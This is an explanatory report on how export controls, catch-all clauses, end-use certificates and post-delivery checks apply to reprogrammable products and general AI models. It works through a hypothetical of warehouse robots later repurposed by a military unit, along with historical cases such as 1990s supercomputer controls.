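# Export Controls and AI Systems Whose Use Can Change After Sale

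## How export controls define a product, and why software complicates this

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses. Gyroscopes, for instance, help steer both airliners and missiles. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in a November 2025 paper that the controls are meant to keep such items from contributing to weapons of mass destruction programmes, being used to violate international law, or reaching unapproved recipients.

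A decision made before shipment works fairly well for a product that stays the same afterwards, such as a valve, which will still be a valve in ten years. But if a machine runs software, its owner, its maker or somebody else can give it a new use after delivery without changing the hardware.

### From a list entry to a licence

The United States has one of the most detailed systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs dual-use export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last concerns recipients who finance, contract for or ship goods to a weapons project.

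"What the item is" here means only its place on the Commerce Control List, the official American list of items that may need an export licence. Entries mostly describe technical features. Entry 2A226, for example, covers valves that have a nominal size of 5 mm or more, have a bellows seal, and are made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. In the code, 2 stands for materials processing and A for equipment; a D would mean software and an E technology. An engineer can check whether a valve fits the entry using a drawing and a materials certificate. The exporter normally classifies the item without BIS's help, and an exporter who gets it wrong still needs any licence the correct classification requires.

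Each entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up those reasons in the Country Chart, a table of destinations and reasons for control. An X in the cell for a given destination and reason means the shipment needs a licence unless a written exception applies. Goods that fall under the regulations but match no entry are classed as EAR99, and the exporter skips the chart for them.

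BIS's *General Prohibitions* therefore states that a person may trade without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. Some prohibitions also apply to unlisted goods because they concern forbidden users and uses. These include catch-all clauses, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its known or suspected end use or end user. The regulations do not cover most software and technology that is already publicly available.

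### Where the lists come from

Four international groups of governments, known as regimes, agree on most of the entries in export control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 participating governments, covers nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use goods that could help make a nuclear explosive. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets, drones, and related parts and know-how. The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and equipment that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons.

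Export control regimes do not issue licences, and their texts bind exporters only through national law. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding, not a treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that its guidelines are not legally binding and that participants apply them through national legislation. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, the state concerned likewise decides whether to grant or refuse each transfer. In the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), a letter beneath an entry shows which regime it came from: W for Wassenaar, M for the MTCR, and A for the Australia Group.

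Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group work by consensus, so their decisions are slow and have recently been easy to block. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states, along with the European Union, then adopted those controls on their own. The EU's 2025 update was the first to include items that no regime had listed, such as quantum computers. Lists that governments revise once a year, and only when they can agree, are poorly suited to products that change every few weeks.

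### Design purpose, capability and actual use

A government can control an item based on what it was designed for, what it can do, or what someone uses it for. For an artillery shell, these are the same, so nobody needs to separate them. Much of the difficulty with reprogrammable goods comes from cases where they differ.

Export controls have long defined some products by the purpose they were designed for. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, restricts the supply of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium (quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls*, 2026). By the early 1990s, suppliers had learned that such wording could miss dual-use goods. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one party to the treaty had pursued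 a secret weapons programme largely by buying dual-use goods that the group's guidelines did not cover and using them to build equipment that the guidelines did cover. In response, the group added a second list in 1992, for dual-use items, with technical detail in its entries.

The American version of the design test is the term "specially designed". The present definition took effect on 15 October 2013 and applies only where a list entry uses the phrase, as BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain. The definition has two steps, set out in BIS's *Definitions of Terms*. Under the first, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or functions that the entry describes. A part, an accessory or a piece of software also counts if it is for use in or with a listed item. The second step excludes some parts, accessories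 and software. One exclusion covers a general-purpose product that its developer made with no knowledge of a use in any particular commodity or type of commodity. The developer must show this with documents from the time, such as design concepts, marketing plans or contracts. The separate American rules on arms exports define the term in nearly the same way, as the eCFR's *Specially designed* page shows.

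BIS illustrates the first step with a garage door opener. Entry 1A007 covers devices specially designed to set off explosive charges by electrical means. An opener sends an encoded signal that makes another machine act, so somebody could use one to set off a charge. But it is not specially designed for that purpose, because its range is short and its encoding is simpler than detonation equipment usually requires. A transmitter with a longer range, interference-resistant encoding, and signals specific to blasting caps would fall within the entry.

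This test depends on the properties an item acquired in development, so a buyer's later conduct doesn't affect the result. The garage door opener stays outside entry 1A007 even if someone wires it to a bomb. The release for general-purpose products covers parts, accessories and software, but not a complete machine such as a robot.

The missile regime defines "specially designed" more narrowly. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), an item is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. The annex also uses broader terms. "Designed or modified" covers an item whose properties make it fit for a particular application, even if it suits others too. The annex's example is a titanium-coated pump built for a missile, which could also move corrosive fluids other than propellant. "Usable in" and "capable of" cover anything suitable for a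 particular purpose, even if nobody configured it for that purpose. A general-purpose programmable machine will almost never meet the narrowest of these terms but will very often meet the broadest, so a control can cover almost none of a market or almost all of it, depending on which term it uses.

Capability controls set a numerical threshold that applies regardless of a product's purpose. The best-known threshold in the missile field covers complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, so it includes space launch vehicles as well as ballistic missiles. The annex bases range on the design, assuming full tanks and, for a drone, a one-way flight, and disregards operational restrictions and the limits of a data link. A drone that could fly 400 km therefore has a range of 400 km under the annex, even if its radio reaches only 50 km. Governments also have to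 consider that an operator can trade payload for distance. The controls thus measure what a machine could do, even if nobody has yet made it do so.

Governments usually care most about how a product will actually be used, but nobody can observe that at the time of sale. A licensing officer must predict it from the buyer's statements, the buyer's record and any intelligence the government holds.

### Computers and machine tools

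The UK list defines a digital computer partly by its stored instructions, which must be modifiable. The design purpose of such a machine is a poor guide to its use, since the maker built it to run whatever program the owner loads. Its capability is measured by speed. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops, or 10^17 double-precision calculations a second, within 41,600 cubic feet (there is an alternative figure for single precision). The number is precise, but it is the same whether the machine models monsoons or warheads, because the use depends on which program is running.

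A programmable milling machine raises the same problem. Under the missile regime's definition, manufacturing equipment is specially designed to make a certain component only if it cannot make other kinds. A programmable machine can make other kinds, more or less by definition, so a test of design purpose does not cover it. The same machine may make a pump housing with one program file and a missile part with the next. A precision threshold would cover the machine, but it would also cover every other machine of that precision, including those in factories that make only pumps.

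States' reluctance to disrupt ordinary trade explains many of the gaps in the control lists. The Wassenaar guidelines, as SIPRI quotes them, advise against listing materials or components in general commercial use. SIPRI's main example is face recognition. Civilian firms have made most of the key advances since the 2000s, and the software now unlocks phones and checks the identity of bank customers. In 2023 the US military reportedly hired RealNetworks to adapt its SAFR face-recognition software for a small autonomous drone. Wassenaar has no specific entry for the technology. In July 2024 BIS proposed a US entry for systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but SIPRI found no evidence that it was adopted. Even if it had been, that wording would probably not have covered a program written for phones that somebody later used to scan crowds.

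### The AI terms

An AI model adds another layer of software that people can change. A working model consists of its architecture, which is the fixed layout of its calculations, and its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change what it does. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded beside it, and removing the adapter restores the original behaviour. "Skill module" is a broader term for any add-on that gives a model or robot a new task, whether an adapter, a control program or just a file of instructions.

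A general model is more like the computer than the valve. It has no single design purpose, and there is no agreed unit for measuring what it can do. When BIS first listed model weights, in its January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, it instead measured the number of operations used in training. The entry covered closed-weight models (those whose developers had not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS treated that figure as a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The entry, 4E091, classified weights as technology rather than software, within the category for computers. BIS has since abandoned that control. The government has also acted without a general threshold. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing two named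 models to any foreign person, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

### The case of the warehouse robots

Suppose a firm sells 200 warehouse robots to a logistics company abroad. Each has wheels, an arm, cameras and an onboard general model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movement. Neither the robots nor the model meets any technical threshold for control. The destination is not under embargo, the buyer is not on any list of forbidden parties, and the buyer truthfully says the robots will move boxes. Under the American rules, the robots would be EAR99 goods and need no licence.

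Six months later, a military unit in the same country is using the robots to follow and track people. The hardware is unchanged and they are still warehouse robots by design, but their use has changed completely. It is debatable whether they had the capability to follow people when they were sold or gained it later, because a robot that works safely among staff already has to detect people and predict where they will walk.

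The UK government's military list defines a "robot" as a mechanism that is multifunctional and that the user can program without mechanical intervention. The definition excludes machines whose movements follow a fixed sequence set by pins or cams. A mechanical arm therefore counts as a robot partly because it can be given new tasks, although meeting the definition does not by itself make the arm subject to control.

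The new behaviour could arrive by four routes.

| Route | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's update | The maker, from its home country | It sends new software or weights that let the robots follow a person |
| A third party's module | An outside developer, and the owner who installs the module | The developer supplies a tracking skill that runs on the robots |
| The owner's retraining | The owner, or the military unit | It gathers footage and fine-tunes the on-board model itself |
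| A change to a model the maker hosts | The maker, on its own servers | It alters a larger model that the robots consult over a network |

When a maker sends a software update across a border, it knows what the update does but may not know who will use it. For example, a maker could in good faith release to every customer a function that lets a robot follow a warehouse worker with a cart, but the same function would also let the robot follow a pedestrian.

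When a third party supplies a module, the maker may know nothing about it. The module's developer could live in the buyer's country, the maker's country or another one, and may never have dealt with the maker. A module that is only a page of instructions may not look much like a product.

The owner can retrain the model without any further transfer. The robots, footage and engineers can all be in one country, and the maker's only contribution can be the weights it lawfully shipped six months earlier.

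If the robots also send difficult decisions to a larger model hosted in the maker's data centre, the maker might retrain that model at the customer's request or for its own reasons. Either way, the altered weights stay on the maker's servers. The robots send camera images out of the buyer's country and receive instructions such as "turn left" or "keep following".

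## Catch-all clauses: controlling unlisted goods by their use

The warehouse robots needed no licence because they matched no list entry and the buyer planned to use them only to move boxes. If the seller had known that the buyer wanted them to stack chemical shells, it would have needed a licence for the same machines. That requirement comes from catch-all clauses, which depend on what the seller knows or what a government tells it.

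### Origins in Iraq and Libya

Governments adopted catch-all clauses after Western goods turned up in weapons programmes despite the control lists. In the 1980s the West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, which Libya presented as a pharmaceutical factory. Iraq bought machine tools, chemical equipment and electronics from Western firms for its nuclear, chemical and missile programmes, and many of these goods were unlisted. Listing every such item would have meant requiring a licence from all buyers of ordinary pumps and lathes, while a rule based on use could stop a sale to a weapons plant without affecting a sale to a brewery.

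President George H. W. Bush's administration announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990, and the Commerce Department issued the main rules in 1991. They required a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knew, or the government had told it, that the item was going to a chemical or biological weapons project or to certain missile projects. The European Union adopted its first catch-all in Regulation 3381/94 of December 1994, which covered weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that deliver them. The EU extended this to military uses in embargoed countries in 2000.

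### The European clauses

The current EU law is Regulation 2021/821, four of whose articles deal with unlisted items. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* (2016) contains the regulation's text under the number of the original proposal.

Article 4, the main catch-all, names three uses. The first is any use connected with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, including their handling and storage, or with missiles capable of delivering them. The second is a "military end-use" in a country under an arms embargo. The third is use as a part for a military item illegally exported from a member state.

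"Military end-use" here covers only building the goods into an item on a member state's military list, using them as equipment to develop, produce or maintain such items, and using unfinished products in a plant that makes such items. An army that buys ordinary vans to carry its post is not putting them to a military end-use.

A licence requirement can arise in three ways under Article 4:

- The national authority informs the exporter that the goods are or may be for one of the named uses. The exporter then needs a licence.
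- The exporter is itself aware of such a use. It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
- The exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use. This creates a licence requirement only in member states that have chosen to legislate for it.

Article 5 applies the same structure to unlisted cyber-surveillance items, where the concern is internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. Control depends on an item's design purpose as well as its use, because the article covers only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems.

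Article 9 lets a member state ban exports of unlisted items or require a licence for them for reasons of public security or human rights, including by publishing its own control list. Spain, the Netherlands and France have listed certain emerging technologies, according to the Commission report reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)19* (2025). Under Article 10, an exporter in another member state needs a licence for an item on such a list if the exporter's national authority informs it that the item's use raises a public-security or human-rights concern.

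### The American clauses

Part 744 of the EAR contains the US controls on end uses and end users. According to BIS's overview, separate sections cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses, military and military-intelligence uses, and certain work on supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. The sections differ considerably in which goods and countries they cover.

| Use or user | Where | Which goods need a licence if the exporter knows |
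|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Every country | Any item under the EAR |
| Military | Russia and Belarus | Any item under the EAR |
| Military | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela | Only items named in a supplement |
| Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and a further group that includes Iran and North Korea | Any item under the EAR |

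The American military rule covers users as well as uses. Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, military end users include the armed services, the national guard, the national police, most government intelligence bodies, and anyone whose work supports a military end use. For China, though, the rule alone does not cover EAR99 goods such as the robots, because the supplement does not list them.

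BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* sets stricter rules for military intelligence, which includes any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services. A seller can supply the robots to a Chinese infantry unit without a licence unless BIS requires one, but always needs a licence to supply them to a reconnaissance organisation of the same army, and BIS reviews that application with a presumption of denial.

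Another section controls people's activities as well as goods. It forbids "U.S. persons", including American citizens and companies, to "support" certain weapons and military-intelligence work without a licence. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* defines support to include performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist that work, and moving goods that are outside the EAR between foreign countries. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added military intelligence to this section. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed adding ordinary military end users, but the text in force in August 2026 does not include them.

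### What counts as knowing

Most of the American clauses depend on "knowledge", which BIS defines more broadly than everyday usage does. A person has knowledge of a circumstance if they are sure that it exists or substantially certain that it will occur, or if they are aware of a high probability of either. The government can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts.

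Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, explains that the "high probability" wording is aimed at wilful blindness. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has used the same wording since 1988 to cover companies that deliberately ignore their agents' bribery. The EAR has used it since 1996.

In 2004 BIS proposed lowering the threshold for knowledge from "high probability" to "more likely than not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard. The proposal would also have let officials infer knowledge from a person's disregard of facts without requiring that the person knew those facts. A seller who thought there was a 60% chance that its robots would end up in a weapons plant would have had knowledge under the proposal, but could argue that it did not under the present definition, which still requires a high probability.

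Under BIS guidance, an exporter has no general duty to check a customer's statements unless there are "red flags". If one appears, the exporter must ask about the use, the user and the destination. One standard example is a customer who declines routine installation and training. An exporter would therefore need to question a logistics company that bought 200 robots and wanted no help setting them up.

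The EU regulation doesn't define "aware" or "grounds for suspecting", but its wording distinguishes them. An exporter must notify when it is aware that the goods "are intended" for a named use, so awareness of a mere possibility does not seem to be enough. The suspicion test covers goods that "are or may be intended" for such a use. A trade-press report that the buyer also supplies a missile factory would probably give an exporter grounds for suspicion without making it aware that its goods are intended for missiles. For cyber-surveillance items, Article 5 refers to awareness "according to its due diligence findings", which implies that the exporter has looked into the intended use.

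### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter is a US government notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a specified transaction. The requirement applies whatever the company knew or suspected beforehand. BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* sets out the procedure. BIS first concludes that a particular shipment, or a particular kind of item going to a particular user, carries an unacceptable risk of being used in or diverted to chemical or biological weapons. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at their direction, then tells the company that it needs a licence. The notice can be oral, in which case a signed written notice follows within two working days.

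The military and military-intelligence sections give BIS a similar power, which also covers goods that the general rule omits. BIS can therefore require a licence for EAR99 robots going to a Chinese infantry unit. If the robots are already at sea when the notice arrives, the exporter may not proceed further without a licence.

The procedure is faster than adding an item to a control list because BIS does not have to persuade other governments, write a technical definition or publish a rule. BIS can also act on an unacceptable risk without proving that the buyer is lying.

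The letters are also largely secret. An individual notice goes to one company, and BIS does not have to publish it, so outsiders may learn of it only if the company tells them. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed licences, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The public found out five days later from Nvidia's filing with the stock market regulator. BIS published a general rule on advanced chips that October. The June 2026 order to Anthropic also addressed a single company and named its products.

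European authorities do much the same when they inform an exporter under Article 4. They must normally share relevant details with the other member states, but may withhold sensitive ones. A member state can also suspend an export at customs for a limited period if it has information suggesting that Article 4 may apply.

### How often European governments license unlisted goods

European Commission figures suggest that licensing of unlisted goods is routine. In 2022, "other/non-listed" items made up EUR 1.1 billion of individual export authorisations, or 6% by value, according to the report reproduced by EU Monitor. By 2024 this had risen to EUR 3.2 billion, or 9%, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The category ranked fourth by value that year, behind nuclear equipment, information security products and aerospace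 engines. Because it combines unlisted items with "other" ones, these amounts may overstate the use of catch-alls.

Denials are harder to trace because the totals combine listed and unlisted goods. Member states reported 813 denials worth EUR 0.98 billion in 2022 and 487 worth EUR 0.2 billion in 2024. The Commission gives separate figures for cyber-surveillance items, but these also combine listed and unlisted items. Authorities issued 224 authorisations and 37 denials for cyber-surveillance items in 2022, and 293 authorisations and 13 denials in 2024.

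None of these numbers measures how well the clauses work. An exporter that drops a deal after a warning may never apply for a licence, and a harmful sale that nobody suspected won't appear in the numbers either.

### Do catch-alls solve the problem of reprogrammable goods?

A catch-all clause applies to an exporter when four conditions hold: the item crosses a border, an identifiable exporter sends it, the exporter knows its use or has heard of it from the government, and the clause names that use. The clause applies even if the item is unlisted or gets that use from software. This reasoning is sound, but its practical value depends on how often all four conditions hold once the buyer has the product.

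The clauses clearly cover the use of robots to stack chemical shells at a military depot, since both EU and American law name that use and apply to it in every country. But if the robots are given this job after they are sold, the original sale stays lawful, even if the seller learns of the change six months later. The American test depends on what the exporter knew at the time of export, and the European one concerns goods that an exporter "proposes to export".

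The maker's update fits the argument best. Under the EU regulation, sending software electronically to a destination outside the EU is an export, and the exporter is whoever decides to send it. If the maker has already seen a picture of the depot in a fault report, it is aware of the use and must notify its authority before sending the update. If it sends the same file to every customer and has seen no sign of the depot, the clause does not apply unless the authority informs it.

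Under the regulation, describing technology by telephone to someone outside the EU is also an export, so a call in which the maker's engineer explains to the depot how to write the program can come under Article 4, just as if the maker had sent a file. Repair work at the depot counts as technical assistance, which Article 8 covers only for listed items unless a member state has extended the rule. A maker in the EU could therefore need permission to send the program but not to send an engineer to repair the robots.

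When a third party supplies the module, its developer is the exporter. A developer in the EU who writes a shell-stacking program to order for the depot meets every condition. A developer who lives in the same country as the depot exports nothing from the EU. But if that developer is an American citizen, the American rule on support requires a licence for the work, because it covers services wherever the person performs them. A developer who puts a general stacking module online for anyone to download will usually know nothing about the depot.

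The argument fails when the owner retrains the model, because nothing crosses a border and there is no exporter. American law also regulates in-country transfers, meaning changes of end use or end user within one foreign country. But in this example the operators of a chemical weapons depot would have to apply for the licence, and they are unlikely to do so.

If the maker hosts the model, it is debatable whether anything has crossed a border in the legal sense. The rule on support avoids that question for American companies, because it applies if they knowingly provide a service to a chemical weapons depot. The host is also more able than an ordinary seller to know how the robots are being used, because they send it pictures of what they are doing.

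### When the law does not name the use

The original case, in which a military unit uses the robots to follow people, is harder. Suppose the maker knows about this use and is about to send an update that improves the tracking. In the EU, Article 4 would still not apply, because the country is not under an arms embargo. Even an embargo would make little difference, because the unit is neither building the robots into a listed weapon nor using them to make one.

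Article 5 comes closer to applying, since it names repression and human rights violations, but it requires that an item be designed for covert surveillance, and the robots were not. The update might meet that test if its developers designed it to watch people secretly, though a function that helps a robot follow a warehouse worker would not. The maker's government could still require a licence on human-rights grounds under Article 9.

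Under American law, whether the maker needs a licence depends on the country. It needs one if the unit belongs to the Russian or Belarusian armed forces. If the unit belongs to the Chinese army, the maker needs a licence only if the unit does intelligence or reconnaissance work, or if BIS has sent a notice. The military rules do not apply to most other armies, so BIS cannot send a notice under them. It could instead add the unit to the Entity List, its published list of organisations that act against American security or foreign policy interests, and set a licence requirement there.

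The maker in this example already knows everything, so more knowledge would not close these gaps. Legislators could name more uses, but a clause that covered everything any army does would also cover the vans, laptops and boots that armies buy.

### Exporters who do not know

Catch-alls also have a well-known weakness, which is that they depend on what the exporter knows. Exporters are generally allowed to believe their customers unless there are red flags, so a buyer who plans to misuse the goods can defeat the clause with a good cover story. Even an honest buyer can't disclose a use that nobody has thought of yet.

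The power to inform exporters is meant for cases where a government may have intelligence that a seller lacks. It works only if officials notice the transaction. According to the European Commission, the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administered dual-use controls across the EU in 2024, when there were 133,470 authorisations and notifications. Those officials are unlikely to notice the export of an unlisted robot, and even less likely to notice a file that changes what the robot does.

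Connected products help in a different way. A robot that reports its faults, location and camera images gives its maker evidence of how it is used, which the maker of a valve never had. Under the American definition of knowledge, a maker that ignores such evidence may be found to have consciously disregarded known facts. That risk also gives makers a reason to collect less data. Wilful avoidance of facts counts against an exporter too, but a company that kept images on the robot to protect warehouse workers' privacy would have a good defence.

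### Uneven rules and honest sellers

Within the EU, a seller's duties depend on where it is based. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) records that 16 member states, including Italy, Austria and Sweden, require a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspecting a use named in Article 4, though Belgium does so only in part. The other 11, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, do not. For unlisted cyber-surveillance items, only 10 states apply the suspicion test, Belgium again only in part. An Austrian robot maker with suspicions about a buyer must therefore apply for a licence, while a German competitor with the same suspicions must apply only if it becomes aware of the use or its authority informs it.

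The rules on awareness and on notices from an authority apply in every member state, which limits the differences between them. Authorities must also check whether another state has refused an "essentially identical transaction" and consult that state before they decide. The regulation defines such a transaction by the item's technical characteristics and its end user or consignee, and doesn't mention the end use. This definition works well when a buyer tries to place the same valve order in two countries. It is less clear whether two orders for the same robot are essentially identical if the software differs.

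Catch-alls also leave honest sellers everywhere uncertain, because they must judge a stranger's intentions and a court may later judge what they must have known. BIS publishes a list of military end users but warns that it is not exhaustive for organisations inside the countries concerned, so a buyer's absence from it does little to show that the buyer is not a military end user. Not having received a letter is no excuse either. A letter settles the matter for the company that receives it, but a rival selling the same robot to the same buyer may not have received one.

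Sellers can pass some of this burden to the government. A European exporter that is aware of a named use notifies the authority, which then decides, and an American exporter can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Both procedures suit a company that sells a few expensive machines and can wait for an answer, but they are much less practical for software. A maker that updates thousands of robots every two weeks can hardly ask about every customer before each update, and an individual who publishes a skill module may not realise that export law could apply.

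## End-use certificates and checks after delivery

Exporters and governments can also ask a buyer for a written promise and later check whether the buyer has kept it. The promise is usually an end-use certificate, a signed statement about who will use the item, for what purpose, and whether the buyer may pass it on. The checks range from a visit by an official to software that reports where a chip is.

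### What a certificate promises

A typical certificate names the seller, the buyer and the final user, describes the goods, and gives the address where the user will keep them. The buyer states the intended use and promises not to use the goods for weapons or resell them without the exporting government's permission. Some certificates also require the buyer to admit inspectors.

The final user normally signs the end-use certificate. Its government sometimes certifies the document too, which gives the exporting state an official body to complain to if the goods go missing. In guidance from the early 2000s, BIS told exporters to obtain a certificate from China's trade ministry for sales to Chinese companies. For sales to companies that were not Chinese legal entities, exporters submitted a BIS form instead.

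Certificates are hard to enforce because the person who signs is usually beyond the reach of the exporting country's courts. The exporter is easier to punish, and commits an offence if it knowingly submits a false certificate. US law also applies to the goods after export, so a foreign buyer that breaks a licence condition violates it, but this matters little to a buyer with no staff or assets within reach of US authorities. Commercial penalties are more practical. A government can refuse the buyer's next licence, and the maker can withhold spare parts and updates.

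The warehouse robots needed no licence, so the law did not require an end-use certificate for them. A careful maker could still write the promises found in such a certificate into its sales contract, but then only the maker could enforce them.

### How certificates fail

Some certificates are forgeries. United Nations investigators reported in 2000 that arms dealers had used forged Togolese certificates to buy Bulgarian weapons for UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement under embargo. An official with time to telephone the supposed signatory can catch a forgery like this.

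A front company is harder to detect because its certificate is genuine. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Drug companies buy AI chips for research, so the order may not have looked odd. Nvidia has started checking for itself whether its buyers are real businesses. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that the company sent field inspectors, telephoned customers and cut its list of approved buyers.

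Buyers can also break a promise after delivery. In 1994 the US government licensed McDonnell Douglas to sell machine tools to a Chinese state company for a planned centre in Beijing that would make airliner parts. The centre was never built, and six of the machines ended up at a factory in Nanchang that also did military work.

A promise about how reprogrammable goods will be used can be broken even if the goods stay where they were delivered. The logistics company could sign in good faith that its robots will only move boxes, and then a new owner or a military unit could take over the warehouse and reprogram them. The serial numbers and address on the certificate would still be correct.

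### Visits and pre-approved buyers

In a post-shipment check, an official goes to the buyer's site, finds the goods and asks what the buyer is doing with them. The official needs the host government's consent and usually makes an appointment.

The Validated End-User programme, which BIS started in 2007, moves most of this work to before the sale. BIS vets a company and its sites, and exporters may then ship approved items there without a separate licence for each order. In return, the company accepts on-site reviews and limits on use. BIS added a version for data centres in 2024 and promised to vet applicants rigorously and require security measures, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. It revised that version in January 2025, in the same package that first added model weights to the control list, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris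 Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025).

Pre-approval suits products that change, because BIS assesses an organisation over several years instead of assessing a single shipment. BIS can also withdraw its approval. In August 2025, it announced that it would do so for Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China. Withdrawal stops future deliveries under the programme, but the buyer keeps the machines it already has.

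### The supercomputers of the 1990s

In the late 1990s, the United States made its most ambitious attempt to check on general-purpose machines after delivery. It measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its thresholds initially depended on the buyer.

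| Date of announcement | Licence threshold for military users in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Licence threshold for civilian users in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

Under the 1996 rules, exporters decided for themselves whether a buyer was civilian when they sold machines rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which is slower than an ordinary phone today. In 1997 several machines reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence.

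Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer in that range to a tier 3 country. Five agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them objected, the exporter needed a licence. Section 1213 of the law, reprinted in Title 50 of the US Code, also required the department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, whether or not it had needed a licence.

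The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* had predicted about two notices a week, based on a Commerce official's figures. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reports 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, or about 16 a week. Agencies let 828 sales go ahead and objected to 101, and the other nine notices were incomplete. The government eventually licensed 16 of the 101 sales. Those licences banned resale without approval and required the exporter to confirm delivery and installation. The user also had to follow a security plan, a document much like an end-use certificate.

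Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received such computers without a licence, so the agencies could stop the next sale to them but not undo the earlier ones.

### What the inspectors could see

The Commerce Department usually sent teams of two agents to a country or group of countries for two or three weeks, or it used trade officers from American embassies. In its guidelines, Commerce told them to record the serial number and, if possible, find out whether anyone had upgraded the machine. The inspectors also asked who had remote access to it and why, and looked for signs of military work, including security that seemed too strict for a commercial site.

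In the first year, officials completed checks on 104 of 390 computers, or 27%. Of the 286 they had not checked, 187 were in China, which did not allow visits until June 1998. Commerce reported that all 104 checks were favourable. In another check, which was still unfinished, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

A favourable result meant an official had seen the machine and noticed nothing inconsistent with the licence or exception. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already warned that the visits showed where a computer was but not how its owner used it. The question about remote access was a good one, but a visitor would generally have to rely on the owner's answer.

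The rules on upgrades covered one way a computer can change after sale. The threshold had risen to 190,000 MTOPS by the early 2000s, and BIS guidance from that time also required reports on licensed upgrades above it. This worked because an upgrade usually meant new processors, which an exporter had to ship, but installing a new program did not raise a computer's MTOPS.

### Linking ordinary computers together

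A more basic problem with the thresholds was that anyone could link many small computers into a cluster and run them as one large machine. By 1999 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the threshold that the president set in August 2000. One of these clusters was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO found in its December 2000 report, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, that controls on individual machines could not prevent people from building such clusters.

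The president's reports to Congress argued that military applications require more than hardware, and that most countries were unlikely to use such machines effectively. Some evidence supported this. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software staff had to do much of the scheduling by hand. But they also said that people in China and India already had the expertise to build clusters.

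Clustering smaller computers got around the inspections as well as the thresholds. The law required inspections of machines above 2,000 MTOPS, so it did not cover a room of smaller computers, even if together they were faster than any machine that was inspected. No single sale of these computers would have looked suspicious.

### Machine tools that notice when someone moves them

Some makers, including the Japanese company DMG Mori, build a sensor into their machine tools that detects when someone moves the machine. The controller then locks the machine until the maker confirms the new site and supplies a code. Such a lock could have stopped the machines in Nanchang from running, or at least made the buyer explain the move.

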